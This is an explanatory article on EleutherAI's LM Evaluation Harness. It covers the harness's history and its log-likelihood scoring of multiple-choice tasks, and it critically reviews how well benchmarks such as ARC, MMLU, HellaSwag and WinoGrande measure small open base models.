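# The LM Evaluation Harness and the comparison of small open language models

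## What is the LM Evaluation Harness, and why is it used on small open models?

The LM Evaluation Harness, also called lm-eval or the harness, is an open-source library for running language models on benchmark tasks and scoring the results. It is made by EleutherAI, a research group that began in 2020 with volunteers on the chat platform Discord. The library includes more than 60 academic benchmarks, with hundreds of subtasks and variants, according to the project's introductory page, *Language Model Evaluation Harness*. Developers of small open models, those with roughly 100 million to 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), commonly report harness scores on a handful of these tasks and often rank models by the plain average of the scores.

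### Base models and benchmark tasks

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text, before any training to follow instructions. It reads text as tokens, each often a word or part of one, and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "The capital of France is", a decent model puts most of the probability on "Paris" and spreads the rest over tens of thousands of other tokens. To generate text, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

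Nothing in that process requires the model to answer questions. Many web pages are lists of exam questions, so a base model given only one may well write another instead of answering it.

A benchmark task makes it possible to grade such a model by combining a set of questions with known answers, a template that turns each question into a prompt, and a scoring rule. ARC, a collection of school science questions from 2018, is typical. One of its questions is "Which property of a mineral can be determined just by looking at it?" The options are luster (the correct answer), mass, weight and hardness.

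*Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) describes what the harness's developers learned from years of such testing and includes their template for ARC. The prompt is the word "Question:", then the question, then "Answer:" on a new line. The prompt doesn't list the four options. The harness adds each option to the prompt separately and computes its log-likelihood, which is the sum of the log probabilities the model assigns to the option's tokens. The model gets the question right if the correct option has the highest log-likelihood.

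Random guessing among four options scores 25% on average, which is called the chance level. A score is meaningful only when compared with the chance level. For example, 30% is slightly better than guessing on a four-option task, but on a two-option task, where the chance level is 50%, it would suggest a fault in the test.

A zero-shot test gives the model only the question. A few-shot test puts a few solved questions, often five, before it. These examples do not change the model, but they are part of the text it continues, so after five answers in a certain style, a sixth in that style becomes more probable. The examples are especially useful for base models because a short prompt alone may not make the task clear. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) describes this difficulty. The harness takes its solved examples from a dataset's training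 questions when there are any.

### Where the harness came from

EleutherAI started in July 2020 to build a public replica of GPT-3, the large model that OpenAI had just described and kept behind a paid interface. According to the group's own history, *EleutherAI* (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, 2022), most of the early members were software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields. Their work on the replica led to the harness, along with a training dataset and a series of models.

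EleutherAI's replica of GPT-3 would be convincing only if it did as well as GPT-3 on the same tests. The GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, documented most of its test set-ups fairly thoroughly, but OpenAI did not release the code. EleutherAI also couldn't just use code from the benchmarks' creators, because many popular benchmarks, including ARC, appeared before anyone tested models by prompting. The GPT-3 team was the first to recast ARC as a prompt with a continuation to score. Biderman and colleagues note that, outside an appendix to the GPT-3 paper, hardly anyone had written down how multiple choice by log-likelihood works. So EleutherAI wrote its own version of the tests. EleutherAI says its original goal was specifically to compare results with the GPT-3 paper, so it long favoured that paper's way of running a task over the alternatives.

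The code repository dates from 28 August 2020, according to the *lm-eval* entry in Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software. The first archived version, 0.0.1, followed on 2 September 2021 as EleutherAI's *A framework for few-shot language model evaluation*. That archive was 356 kilobytes, compared with 3.5 megabytes for the August 2026 source package.

An early large use of the harness was to test GPT-NeoX-20B, the 20-billion-parameter model that EleutherAI released in 2022. In *GPT-NeoX-20B*, Black, Biderman and colleagues ran the harness on their own model, on open models from the FairSeq project and on GPT-3 models through OpenAI's interface. The harness was built to reproduce the GPT-3 paper's numbers, but their figures for GPT-3 did not always match that paper's, which they attributed to slightly different prompt formatting. They also had to leave out T0 because its interface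 did not give log-likelihoods.

Pythia, a later EleutherAI model family, includes very small models. One example command in the harness's instructions tests a 160-million-parameter Pythia model saved at step 100,000 of its training.

Version 0.4.0 came out in December 2023, and EleutherAI (2023) called it a major refactor. Tasks that had required program code could now be written as short configuration files. As of late 2026, the current version is 0.4.13, released on 31 August 2026. EleutherAI's *Migration Guide* already covers a version 0.5, in which users can switch a task to a different prompt layout by adding a short suffix to its name. Existing task files will still work.

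### A library without a fixed list of tasks

Biderman and colleagues describe the harness as an "orchestration" library, meant to let users run any benchmark they choose on any model. They contrast it with projects that prescribe which benchmarks to run, such as Stanford's HELM.

No official list of tasks defines "the lm-eval suite" or "the harness average", so two developers can both truthfully say that they tested with the harness and have no task in common. Users have settled on certain task sets by habit. One of EleutherAI's example commands runs seven tasks (OpenBookQA, ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, WinoGrande, HellaSwag, PIQA and BoolQ), and many small-model developers report something close to this set, but the command works with any other list. The library also offers some optional named groups, including one for the tasks of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking by the company Hugging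 Face that ran on the harness.

EleutherAI gives each task default settings, which it chooses in a stated order of preference. It first follows agreed practice among people who train large models, then an official implementation, then agreed practice among people who evaluate models. If none of these exists, it picks the version it prefers from those in common use. Biderman and colleagues give practical reasons for putting trainers first. Trainers are hard to persuade, many of them never let outsiders test the models they report on, and most users will follow the trainers' habits anyway.

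### Tasks, back ends and requests

A task in the harness is usually a file in YAML, a plain-text format for settings. The file for ARC's easy half names the dataset, gives the prompt template, specifies where to find the options and the right answer, and lists the metrics to compute and a version number. The file for the challenge half is only three lines long because it reuses everything from the easy half's file except the task and dataset names. A developer can change a prompt by editing one line, and can share a test's settings by sharing the file and the library version.

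The harness runs a model through a back end, usually Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading open models. Other back ends include vLLM, which is faster, and connections to commercial services. EleutherAI treats the Transformers results as the reference because vLLM occasionally gives different outputs.

A task sends only text to the back end, which returns text or probabilities. The back end splits the text into tokens. Every family of models does this differently, so a task file that handled tokens would need rewriting for each family.

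A task can put three kinds of request to a model:

- A log-likelihood request contains a prompt and a continuation, and asks how probable the model makes the continuation. Multiple-choice tasks send one for each option.
- A perplexity request has no separate prompt. It measures how well the model predicts a whole document, and the harness can convert the result into bits per byte, a figure that allows comparison between models with different tokens.
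- A generation request lets the model write until it reaches a stopping point. The harness then has to find the answer in what the model wrote, usually by searching for a pattern.

After that the harness compares the responses with the right answers, averages over the questions and prints a table. EleutherAI's *Quickstart*, a beginner's guide, includes one for GPT-2, OpenAI's model of 2019, on HellaSwag, where the model has to pick the right one of four endings to a short passage. The zero-shot score is 28.9% by raw log-likelihood and 31.1% after an adjustment for the length of the endings, against a chance level of 25%. Next to each score stands its standard error, the typical size of the error that comes from testing on a limited sample of questions; here it is just under half a percentage point. (The sample command above the table tests only 100 questions. The table must come from a much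 longer run, because 100 questions would give a standard error about ten times as large.)

### Why test small base models by log-likelihood?

Asking a question and reading the reply is a poor way to test a small base model. The model may wander off, repeat itself or continue with another question, and a grader then cannot tell whether it lacked the knowledge or failed to put its answer in the expected form. Even a good reply is hard to grade, because the same answer can be worded in many ways, and the best automatic tools for recognising that two sentences mean the same thing are themselves language models. Biderman and colleagues call recognising equivalent answers the key problem of the field. Scoring a fixed set of options avoids this problem because the program only has to compare numbers.

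Comparing the probabilities of answers also detects abilities too weak to appear in a model's writing. A model that could never explain luster may still assign it a higher probability than hardness. Across a thousand such questions, a slight tendency to favor the correct answer raises the score above chance. Biderman and colleagues therefore recommend log-likelihood for smaller and weaker models, particularly base models, to rank those that cannot yet write good text.

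The method needs access to a model's probabilities. With an open model, anyone can download the weights, run the model and read the probability of any continuation, but many commercial services return only finished text. In EleutherAI's table of supported services, Anthropic's models and OpenAI's chat models support only generation requests, so a task like ARC cannot run on them in its usual form. Open weights also let outsiders rerun a developer's tests. For a closed model, they often have to use a different kind of test or rely on the developer's own figures.

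Scoring a given answer also takes less computation than generating one. A single run of the model over a piece of text yields its predictions at every position, so one run is enough to score a whole answer, and a four-option question takes four runs at most. A model generates text one token at a time, so a written answer of 200 tokens takes 200 steps. Biderman and colleagues tested five models, the largest well above the small range, on two benchmarks with two prompt styles each in less than a day on eight graphics processors. At that speed, a developer can test a model many times while it is still in training. Qian and colleagues tested 26 models of 2 billion parameters each throughout their training, using 80 tasks in four languages.

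Hardly anyone, however, uses a language model by comparing the probabilities of four given answers. People have it write, so a test that has the model generate text is closer to actual use. Biderman and colleagues concede this, and cite 2024 work by Lyu and others in which log-likelihood and generation gave conflicting results on the same multiple-choice benchmarks. The problem matters less for a small base model than for a chatbot, because developers of base models mostly want to know whether one training recipe beats another, and a person who wants a chatbot will train the model further first. But a log-likelihood score from the harness does not predict how well a model will write.

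These tasks, such as answering school science questions, are now too easy to distinguish the strongest models of 2026, which work on research-level mathematics and on programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day. Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from late 2023, already scored 81% on the challenge half of ARC when Biderman and colleagues listed the options in the prompt. Llama-2-7B, near the top of the small-model range, scored 43% on the same test.

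## What do the tasks ask, and how well do they measure reasoning and common sense?

Reports on small open models mostly use the same dozen tasks, which date from 2016 to 2021. In those years researchers usually fine-tuned a pretrained model such as Google's BERT, meaning they trained it further on a dataset's own training questions before testing it. Most of the datasets include many training questions. WinoGrande has 40,938 and OpenBookQA has 4,957. The harness skips fine-tuning and prompts a base model directly. MMLU suited this use from the start because it came with a fixed prompt of five solved examples.

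A dataset's flaws can affect fine-tuned models and base models differently. If the wrong answers tend to be vaguer than the right ones, a fine-tuned model can learn that pattern from thousands of examples. A base model that has never seen the dataset can't, but it may still give a wrong answer a low probability just because the answer is in bad English. Many of the early warnings about these datasets come from experiments on fine-tuned models, so they don't automatically apply to harness scores.

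| Task | Test questions | Answers per question | Chance level | Reported human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 2,376 | 4 | 25% | – |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,172 | 4 | 25% | – |
| OpenBookQA | 500 | 4 | 25% | 91.7% |
| SciQ | 1,000 | 4 | 25% | about 88% |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 4 | 25% | about 90% (estimate for experts) |
| HellaSwag | 10,042* | 4 | 25% | 95.6% |
| PIQA | 1,838* | 2 | 50% | about 95% |
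| WinoGrande | 1,267* | 2 | 50% | about 94% |
| Social IQa | 1,954* | 3 | 33% | about 84% |
| CommonsenseQA | 1,221* | 5 | 20% | about 89% |
| BoolQ | 3,270* | 2 | 50% | about 90% |
| LAMBADA | 5,153 | any word | near 0% | – |

Most of the sizes appear in *OLMES*, a testing standard proposed by Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024). An asterisk marks tasks that are scored on the validation questions because the answers to the test questions are not public. A few ARC questions have three or five answer choices. The human scores are not strictly comparable, because HellaSwag's comes from a majority vote of five crowd workers, while OpenBookQA's is a deliberately cautious estimate for a single worker.

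### Science and knowledge questions

*Think you have Solved Question Answering?* (Clark, Cowhey and colleagues, 2018) introduced ARC, a collection of 7,787 science questions from school exams for pupils aged about 8 to 13. Clark and colleagues wanted a test that a program could not pass just by looking up a sentence, so they ran two simple programs on every question.

One was a search program. It looked through 280 gigabytes of web text for the sentence that best matched the question combined with each answer, and chose the answer with the best match. The other program relied on word association. For a phrase x in the question and a phrase y in an answer, it computed

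log [ p(x, y) / ( p(x) p(y) ) ]

where p(x, y) is the probability of finding both phrases within ten words of each other in the web text, and p(x) and p(y) are the probabilities of finding each one anywhere. A positive value means that the phrases appear together more often than coincidence would explain. The program averaged this value over all pairs of phrases and chose the answer with the highest average.

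Questions that both programs got wrong became ARC-Challenge, and all the others became ARC-Easy. "Which property of air does a barometer measure?" is an easy question because the web has many sentences about barometers and air pressure. The question about which property of a mineral one can see is a challenge question because the web text had no sentence like the one needed to answer it, and "mineral" appears unusually often near "hardness", a wrong answer.

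Questions are in the Challenge set because two simple programs failed on them, so they may not require reasoning, even though ARC stands for AI2 Reasoning Challenge. Clark and colleagues sorted 100 of the questions by the kinds of knowledge and reasoning they seemed to need. But Boratko, Padigela and colleagues (2018), in *A Systematic Classification of Knowledge, Reasoning, and Context within the ARC Dataset*, pointed out that this analysis lacked clear definitions and information on the quality of the labels. They wrote definitions and had ten annotators relabel challenge questions. They also found that the science text released with ARC often contained enough to answer a question, although simple search methods returned irrelevant sentences. At least some of the difficulty therefore lay in finding the right sentence.

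Li (2026), in *L20-Edu-135M*, ran the harness on seven models with 111 to 160 million parameters, and four of them scored below chance on ARC-Challenge. The lowest, Cerebras-GPT-111M, got 21.0%, which is too far below the 25% expected from guessing to be bad luck on 1,172 questions. The filter is a likely reason. It kept only questions on which word association leads to a wrong answer, and a tiny language model has probably learned much the same associations. If so, an improvement from 21% to 25% is real progress, even though the model then does no better than guessing.

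OpenBookQA, introduced in *Can a Suit of Armor Conduct Electricity?* (Mihaylov, Clark and colleagues, 2018), imitates an exam in which students may consult a book, in this case a list of 1,326 elementary science facts. Crowd workers took a fact, such as that metal conducts heat, and wrote a question that needs both the fact and some everyday knowledge. One question is which object would let the most heat through: new jeans, a steel spoon, cotton candy or a cotton hat. To answer it, a student also has to know that steel is a metal. As with ARC-Challenge, questions were kept only if a search program and a word-association program both got them wrong. At least four out of five other workers also had to answer each question correctly. In the usual harness version, the model gets the question without the list of facts.

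Mihaylov and colleagues also trained a small neural network that was given only the four answers, without the question. It scored 49.6%, about twice the chance level. A similar network that was also given the question scored 50.2%, only 0.6 points higher. They suggest two reasons why the answers alone were so informative. Some answers, such as "flying cats", are unlikely to be right for any science question. Also, workers who think of the right answer first tend to write three wrong ones that resemble each other.

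Only part of this applies to a base model in the harness. OpenBookQA, like ARC, normally runs in the cloze formulation, which leaves the list of answers out of the prompt. The model therefore can't compare the answers to pick the odd one out, though it can still give "flying cats" a low probability.

A more recent audit, *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026), is more favourable to the science questions. It checked up to 1,000 questions from each of twelve datasets, including ARC, OpenBookQA, MMLU and four of the common-sense sets, using strong chat models as judges and comparing their judgements with people's. One check looked for shortcuts. Three models saw only the answer options, chose one, and then guessed what the question had been. The audit counted a shortcut only if most of them chose correctly but guessed the wrong question.

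It is reasonable to distinguish inferring a missing question from exploiting a shortcut in the answer choices. Given "Styrofoam plates", "motor oil", "medicine" and "soda can", a well-informed reader can guess that the question is about recycling and choose the can. Another reader might choose the can because it's the only drink, without thinking about recycling. On ARC and OpenBookQA, the chat models did well without the question, but often because they had reconstructed it. Balepur and colleagues also checked every item against 19 rules that educators use for writing exams, such as having one clearly best answer and no grammatical giveaways. Datasets taken from student exams, including ARC and MMLU, broke far fewer rules than datasets written by crowd workers or machines. The exam datasets were also more often available online, which raises the risk of contamination, meaning test questions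 in a model's training data.

SciQ began as an attempt to produce exam questions cheaply. In *Crowdsourcing Multiple Choice Science Questions*, Welbl, Liu and Gardner (2017) had crowd workers write questions about paragraphs from 28 science textbooks. Other workers added wrong answers, with suggestions from a program trained on real exams. This produced 13,679 questions for $10,415, and people could not tell them from real exam questions. A typical one is "What is the least dangerous radioactive decay?", with alpha, beta, gamma and "zeta" decay as the answer choices.

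Welbl and colleagues designed SciQ for training models as much as for testing them, and they included the source paragraph with most questions. The harness puts that paragraph in the prompt. For the question about radioactive decay, the paragraph states that alpha decay is the least dangerous. In this form SciQ largely tests whether a model can find an answer a few lines above the question, so a high score is weak evidence that the model knows any science.

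MMLU is much broader, with questions in 57 subjects, including mathematics, history, law and computer science. Students collected the questions from free online sources. The questions can be flawed. For example, two reputable sources give conflicting answers to one about how corrupt Ethiopians thought their political parties were in 2013.

Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had 14 experts check 100 questions from every subject, tracing each to its original source where they could. The team published the result as MMLU-Redux. They found errors in more than 9% of the sample and estimate that 6.49% of all MMLU questions have errors. The error rate varies widely by subject. In virology, 57 of the 100 questions had errors, and about a third of the 100 had a wrong answer marked as correct. More than 20% of the questions on logical fallacies and college chemistry had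 errors. Some long chemistry questions lost their last answer because a program split the question in two and turned the second half into answer A. An econometrics question refers to an "equation 16" that isn't included. In a formal logic question, a formula is marked right with a pair of brackets and wrong without them, although the brackets make no difference.

Gema and colleagues say that these errors change how models rank, but their evidence for this is weaker than the error counts. In their most striking case, Llama 3.1 405B moves from 16th place in virology to first after the faulty questions are removed. Only 43 questions remain, however, and the four models that share first place with 93% are just one question ahead of the next three, which have 91%. The old ranking also covers a whole public leaderboard, while the new one covers ten models.

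Label errors should matter even less for small base models. A model that has learned no virology scores about 25% on the virology questions whether or not the marked answers are correct. If two models both score at chance on the 6.49% of questions with errors, a true gap of 10 points between them shrinks to about 9.4. These errors mainly limit how high a very good model can score.

### Adversarial filtering

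For the common-sense tasks, the main problem was how to produce wrong answers. People who write them favour a certain style or certain words, and a fine-tuned model learns to spot these patterns. Machine-written answers have such patterns too. In an earlier dataset called SWAG, a model had to choose among four endings to a video caption, three of them machine-written, and fine-tuned BERT reached 86.7%. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *HellaSwag*, then trained and tested BERT on the endings alone. It still got 74.8%, so most of its success had little to do with the caption.

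Their remedy, which they had already used in a weaker form for SWAG, was adversarial filtering. It works as follows:

1. A language model writes many wrong endings for each passage. For HellaSwag this was OpenAI's first GPT.
2. The researchers split the passages at random into two parts and train a classifier, here the large version of BERT, on one part to tell real endings from machine-written ones.
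3. In the other part, they replace the wrong endings that the classifier spots easily with endings that are harder for it.
4. They make a new random split, train a new classifier, and repeat until its accuracy stops falling.
5. Crowd workers go through the result, and the researchers replace machine-written endings that people find realistic.

For how-to articles, filtering brought BERT's accuracy down to about 35% with one-sentence endings, 40% with two sentences and 50% with three. Longer endings were easier for BERT because the model writing the wrong endings had more chances to make a visible mistake. People also need those mistakes to tell which ending is wrong, so the researchers settled on two sentences. On the finished dataset, people scored 95.6%, while the large version of BERT scored 47.3% even after fine-tuning.

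WinoGrande filters its questions with AFLite, a lighter relative of this method. AFLite uses a pretrained model to turn each question into a list of numbers, trains many simple classifiers on random portions of the data, and removes the questions they answer too easily. HellaSwag's filter instead keeps the question and replaces wrong endings.

A filter like this makes a dataset hard for the model used as the filter and for similar models. The questions that remain may be hard for reasons unrelated to common sense, and later models may not find them hard. Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from 2024, scores 62% on HellaSwag without any fine-tuning.

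### Common sense

HellaSwag's passages come from video captions and from WikiHow, a site of how-to articles. In one item, about removing roof shingles, a man is sitting on a roof, and the model has to choose whether he next wraps a pair of skis, rips "level tiles" off, holds a Rubik's cube, or starts pulling up roofing. The last option is correct, though a reasonable reader might also accept the tiles.

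For *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (first titled *What the HellaSwag?*), Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash label all 10,042 validation items for such problems. It marked grammatical mistakes or typos in 30.9% of the passages, 24.1% of the correct endings and 68.6% of the sets of wrong endings. It labelled more than one ending as acceptable in 8.0% of the items. In 85.1%, it labelled at least one wrong ending as nonsense in its own right, such as a recommendation of car seats made of "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl".

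The last figure is not very reliable, because two people who labelled 100 of the items agreed only 40% of the time on whether an item had a nonsensical ending. The grammar counts are more reliable, since the same two people agreed on them 73% to 86% of the time.

In a second experiment, which needed no judge, Chizhov and colleagues removed the passage and had ten models choose among the endings alone. On average, 68% of the choices stayed the same. Without the passage, all ten models got the same 18% of the items right. Memorised answers can't be the main reason the choices stayed the same, because many of the unchanged choices were wrong.

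The 68% shows a serious weakness, but the passage still helps. For Llama 3.2 1B, the published breakdown implies an accuracy of 47% without the passage and 62% with it. Chance is 25%, so the endings alone account for 22 of the model's 37 points above chance, and the passage adds the other 15. The model also does better when the correct ending is the longest (72%) than when it isn't (59%), though the size of such effects can depend on how a test adjusts for length.

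HellaSwag's faults have proved hard to remove. The first version of Chizhov and colleagues' paper came with GoldenSwag, a filtered subset of HellaSwag, and Balepur and colleagues audited both datasets. The share of items with several right answers fell from 18% in HellaSwag to 4% in GoldenSwag, and the share with uneven answer lengths fell from 52% to 43%. But grammatical mismatches between passage and endings rose from 68% to 79% of items, and shortcuts from 31% to 34%. These figures depend a good deal on the judge, since the 18% for several right answers is more than twice Gemini's count. Chizhov and colleagues now warn that strict filtering would remove most of the video captions and leave a narrow test on how-to articles.

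PIQA is about everyday physics. Each item states a goal and two ways to reach it, for example applying eyeshadow without a brush by using a cotton swab or a toothpick. Its makers wanted to know whether a model trained only on text has learned how objects behave. Chizhov and colleagues ran it on Gemma 3 12B, which is somewhat larger than a small model. The model scored 86.4% with the goal, 77.1% without it, and 71.4% when lorem ipsum text replaced it.

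This may be less damaging than the similar result for HellaSwag. Some wrong solutions, such as putting eyeshadow on with a toothpick, are bad ideas whatever the goal, and recognising that takes some knowledge of everyday objects. However, 34% of PIQA's wrong solutions had language errors, compared with 13% of the correct ones, so part of the 77.1% could come from choosing the better-written solution. Nobody has measured how much each contributes. Global PIQA, a newer and manually corrected version, has far fewer errors in its 100 English items, and Gemma still scored 79.7% on it without the goal, which suggests that bad grammar isn't the main reason for the high scores.

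WinoGrande grew out of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of 273 puzzles from 2012. In the best-known puzzle, "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it is too large," the solver must decide what "it" refers to. The answer is the trophy, but it changes to the suitcase if "small" replaces "large". Experts wrote these pairs hoping that nobody could solve them from word statistics, since trophies and suitcases can both be large or small. WinoGrande's crowd workers wrote many more in the same style, with a blank in place of the pronoun. In one, the speaker buys a steel property and a wooden property, and "the _ property was harder".

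Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Back to Square One*, tested how much of the progress on these puzzles was real. They gave a point only when a model solved both sentences of a pair, which lowers the chance level from 50% to 25%. They also made versions that nobody should be able to solve. For example, they deleted both candidates, leaving "doesn't fit into because it is too large". A large RoBERTa model (a successor of BERT), fine-tuned on WinoGrande's training questions, got these results:

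| Test | Single sentences | Both sentences of a pair |
|---|---|---|
| Chance level | 50% | 25% |
| Winograd Schema Challenge | 89.7% | 79.4% |
| The same, candidates deleted | 60.7% | 40.4% |
| WinoGrande | 71.5% | 58.5% |
| The same, candidates deleted | 53.1% | 31.1% |

The experts' puzzles leak a good deal of information and WinoGrande leaks much less, which Elazar and colleagues attribute to the AFLite filter. The filter seems to have worked, at least on sentences that still have their partner. Sentences without a partner appear to be easier, since the model scored 78.3% on the full validation set, which includes them.

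Elazar and colleagues then tested six models, without any fine-tuning, on a rewritten version of the puzzles. On WinoGrande, the best model got 58.7% of single sentences right but only 20.8% of pairs. A model that prefers the same answer in both sentences of a pair always gets exactly one right, so it scores 50% on single sentences and zero on pairs. These models were evidently doing something similar. All six were BERT-era models that fill in gaps, so the result does not apply to present models. But the smallest present models do no better on the ordinary version. In Li's tests, the seven models scored between 49.0% and 52.7%, and with 1,267 questions even the best of those scores is hard to tell from guessing.

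Chizhov and colleagues also found that WinoGrande was the only one of their four datasets on which Gemma 3 12B fell to chance without the question. HellaSwag shows clear differences between models partly because there are several ways to do well on it. Most of those ways don't work on WinoGrande, so a model with 135 million parameters has few ways left to score well.

Social IQa covers people's motives and reactions. In a typical item, Jordan leans towards Tracy to tell her a secret, and the model has to identify the reason, which is to keep anyone else from hearing. For CommonsenseQA, crowd workers took related concepts from ConceptNet, a database of everyday relations between concepts, and wrote questions that only one of those concepts would answer. One question is where on a river you can hold a cup upright to catch water on a sunny day. The answer is a waterfall, and the wrong answers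 include a bridge and a valley.

The evidence on Social IQa and CommonsenseQA comes mainly from Balepur and colleagues. They found shortcuts in 23% of the Social IQa items. Ten chat models averaged 79% on Social IQa items that broke two or more of the 19 writing rules, and 97% on the cleaner items. On CommonsenseQA, they averaged 77% and 89%. For a strong model, much of the remaining difficulty in Social IQa seems to be working out what the question writer meant. The comparison can't prove this, because badly written items may also describe harder situations.

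### Reading and word prediction

BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions that people typed into Google, each paired with a Wikipedia passage. For example, "Has the UK been hit by a hurricane?" comes with a passage on the Great Storm of 1987. Its creators wanted natural questions from people who didn't know the answer, and found that these often take some inference. The passage may describe hurricane-force winds without stating outright that a hurricane hit the UK.

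The table's chance level of 50% is misleading for BoolQ because about 62% of the answers are "yes". A program that always answers "yes" would score 12 points above that level without reading anything. A small model that scores 60% may only favor one of the two words, regardless of the passage, and a slight change to the prompt can alter that preference. Developers can check for this by counting how often the model answers "yes" or by scoring the "yes" and "no" questions separately.

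LAMBADA has no list of answers, so the model has to predict the last word of a passage from a novel. In one passage, the narrator begs a man not to put chains on her, and the final sentence says that he put down the "chains", which is the word to predict. The dataset includes only passages whose last word people could guess from the whole text but not from the last sentence alone, so that a model would have to use the wider context.

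This design has no wrong answer options, so it avoids the problems they cause. The task is also close to what base models learn in training, and even tiny models differ widely on it. In Li's tests, they scored from 12.3% to 42.9%, while their WinoGrande scores were within four points of each other. It is less clear what the task measures. The missing word has often already appeared in the passage, as "chains" has, and a model can get such items right by repeating a prominent earlier word. The passages are also fiction, and a model trained mostly on educational web pages will have seen less of it. A low LAMBADA score can therefore reflect the training data as much as a poor use of context. Neither Balepur and colleagues nor Chizhov and colleagues included LAMBADA or BoolQ in their audits.

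### Can a flawed task still put models in the right order?

Developers can reply that they mostly want to compare models, not measure common sense, and that a flawed test can still show which of two models is better. Chizhov and colleagues partly agree. They write that HellaSwag may still give developers a useful signal when combined with other tests, but not as the sole basis for choosing a model.

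The argument can be tested by removing the flawed items and checking whether the models' ranking changes. Balepur and colleagues did this with ten chat models on all twelve of their datasets combined. The ranking did not change when they removed the items that had shortcuts. When they removed the items that broke two or more writing rules, some models moved by up to two places, a larger change than when they removed the same number of items at random. For instance, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from third to first, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet fell from second to fourth.

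This result somewhat supports the defence, but the ten models ranged from 53% to 88%, and a gap that large is hard to reverse. The only models that changed places already had similar scores. Balepur and colleagues suspect that the order would shift more among models of similar ability, such as successive versions of one model in training, which are the comparisons developers of small models use these tasks to make. The chat models also chose from a visible list of answers, which small base models normally don't. Repeating the test with base models in the cloze formulation would be more informative.

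HellaSwag allows another check, because Chizhov and colleagues published enough detail to work out each model's score with and without the passage. These are their eight small models, with scores rounded to whole points:

| Model | With the passage | Endings only | Gain from the passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 69% | 52% | 17 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66% | 48% | 18 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 62% | 47% | 15 |
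| Granite 3.1 1B | 62% | 47% | 15 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 59% | 44% | 15 |
| Pythia 1B | 45% | 37% | 8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 1.5B | 42% | 32% | 10 |
| PleIAs 1B | 41% | 34% | 7 |

The endings alone rank the models in almost the same order as the full task. Only the last two change places, and they were one point apart. The order is therefore stable, as the defence requires, but much of it reflects how well each model recognises normal English. That is useful to know about a language model, but it is a poor measure of common sense. SmolLM2 beats Gemma by 10 points on the full task and by 8 points on the endings alone. The top five models gain nearly the same amount from the passage.

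The defence would be stronger if HellaSwag ranked models in the same order as a test that models can't pass without seeing the question. WinoGrande is the closest to such a test, but the smallest models score no better than chance on it, so only the larger of the small models can be compared this way. Developers can also check whether a task's ranking of small models predicts which training recipe will work best at a larger scale. A task could be useful for that prediction without measuring common sense.

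## How does the harness turn a model's probabilities into a score?

Most steps in scoring a multiple-choice question are routine, but comparing a short answer with a long one is difficult because a longer text nearly always has a lower probability.

The question and probabilities in the following example are invented. The question is "Why does a puddle disappear on a warm day?", and the possible answers are "frost" and the correct one, "the water evaporates".

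### From dataset to prompt

A dataset is a table in which each row holds a question, its possible answers and a label for the right one. According to EleutherAI's *Concepts & Architecture*, the harness turns each row into a test item by filling in the task's prompt template. A stray space in the dataset ends up in the prompt unless the template trims the text. EleutherAI's *Your First Task*, a guide to adding tasks, includes a command that prints the finished prompts for a few questions. Checking this output is the easiest way to catch such flaws.

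Most datasets are divided into splits, usually one each for training, validation and testing. The harness tests a model on the test split if the task file names one, and otherwise on the validation split, as it does for HellaSwag and PIQA.

### Adding solved examples

The default number of solved examples is zero, so a user who wants a five-shot score normally has to set the number to five. According to Biderman and colleagues, the harness looks for examples first in a split reserved for them, if the task file names one, then in the training split, then in the validation split. As a last resort, it takes them from the test questions, leaving out the question being tested.

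The harness normally picks the examples at random, and a user can set the random seed to get the same ones in a second run. A task file can instead set the harness to take the first few in order. Biderman and colleagues print an MMLU task file that does this with a small split reserved for examples, so every question in a subject comes with the same examples in the same order.

Each example consists of the filled-in template, a space and the correct answer. According to EleutherAI's *Task Configuration Reference*, a blank line separates one example from the next unless the task file sets a different separator. The test question comes last, and its prompt ends at "Answer:". A task can also put a description at the top. MMLU prompts start with a line such as "The following are multiple choice questions (with answers) about chemistry."

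A five-shot prompt for the puddle question would therefore contain six questions and five answers. In the cloze formulation, the examples show only the correct answers. A model can still infer from them how long answers tend to be and whether they are full sentences.

### Computing the log-likelihood of an answer

The harness now sends the model one request for "frost" and another for "the water evaporates", each with the same prompt. If x is the prompt and the answer y consists of the tokens y₁ to yₘ, the log-likelihood of the answer is

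log P(y | x) = log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

The harness adds up the log probabilities of the answer tokens, each given the prompt and the answer tokens before it. Adding the logarithms gives the same ranking as multiplying the probabilities, and it avoids products so small that a computer would round them to zero. The sum leaves out the prompt's own tokens, which affect it only by changing the model's predictions for the answer.

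Biderman and colleagues describe the computation in four steps:

1. Join the tokens of the prompt and the answer, and leave off the answer's last token. The model has to predict that token but doesn't have to read it.
2. Run the model once over the result. At every position it outputs one number for each token in its vocabulary. Keep the outputs from the last m positions, which are the predictions for the answer's m tokens.
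3. Convert these numbers into log probabilities. The conversion, called a log-softmax, scales them so that the probabilities at each position add up to 1.
4. Look up the log probability of each token that the answer actually contains, and add them up.

Suppose the model's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, divides "the water evaporates" into four pieces:

| Token | Log probability | Probability |
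|---|---|---|
| " the" | −4.0 | 1.8% |
| " water" | −3.0 | 5.0% |
| " evapor" | −4.9 | 0.7% |
| "ates" | −0.1 | 90% |
| Whole answer | −12.0 | about 6 in a million |

"Frost" is a single token with a log probability of −6, which corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 400. The probability is low because the model could continue the prompt in many other ways, most of which are not listed answers. The harness compares only the listed answers.

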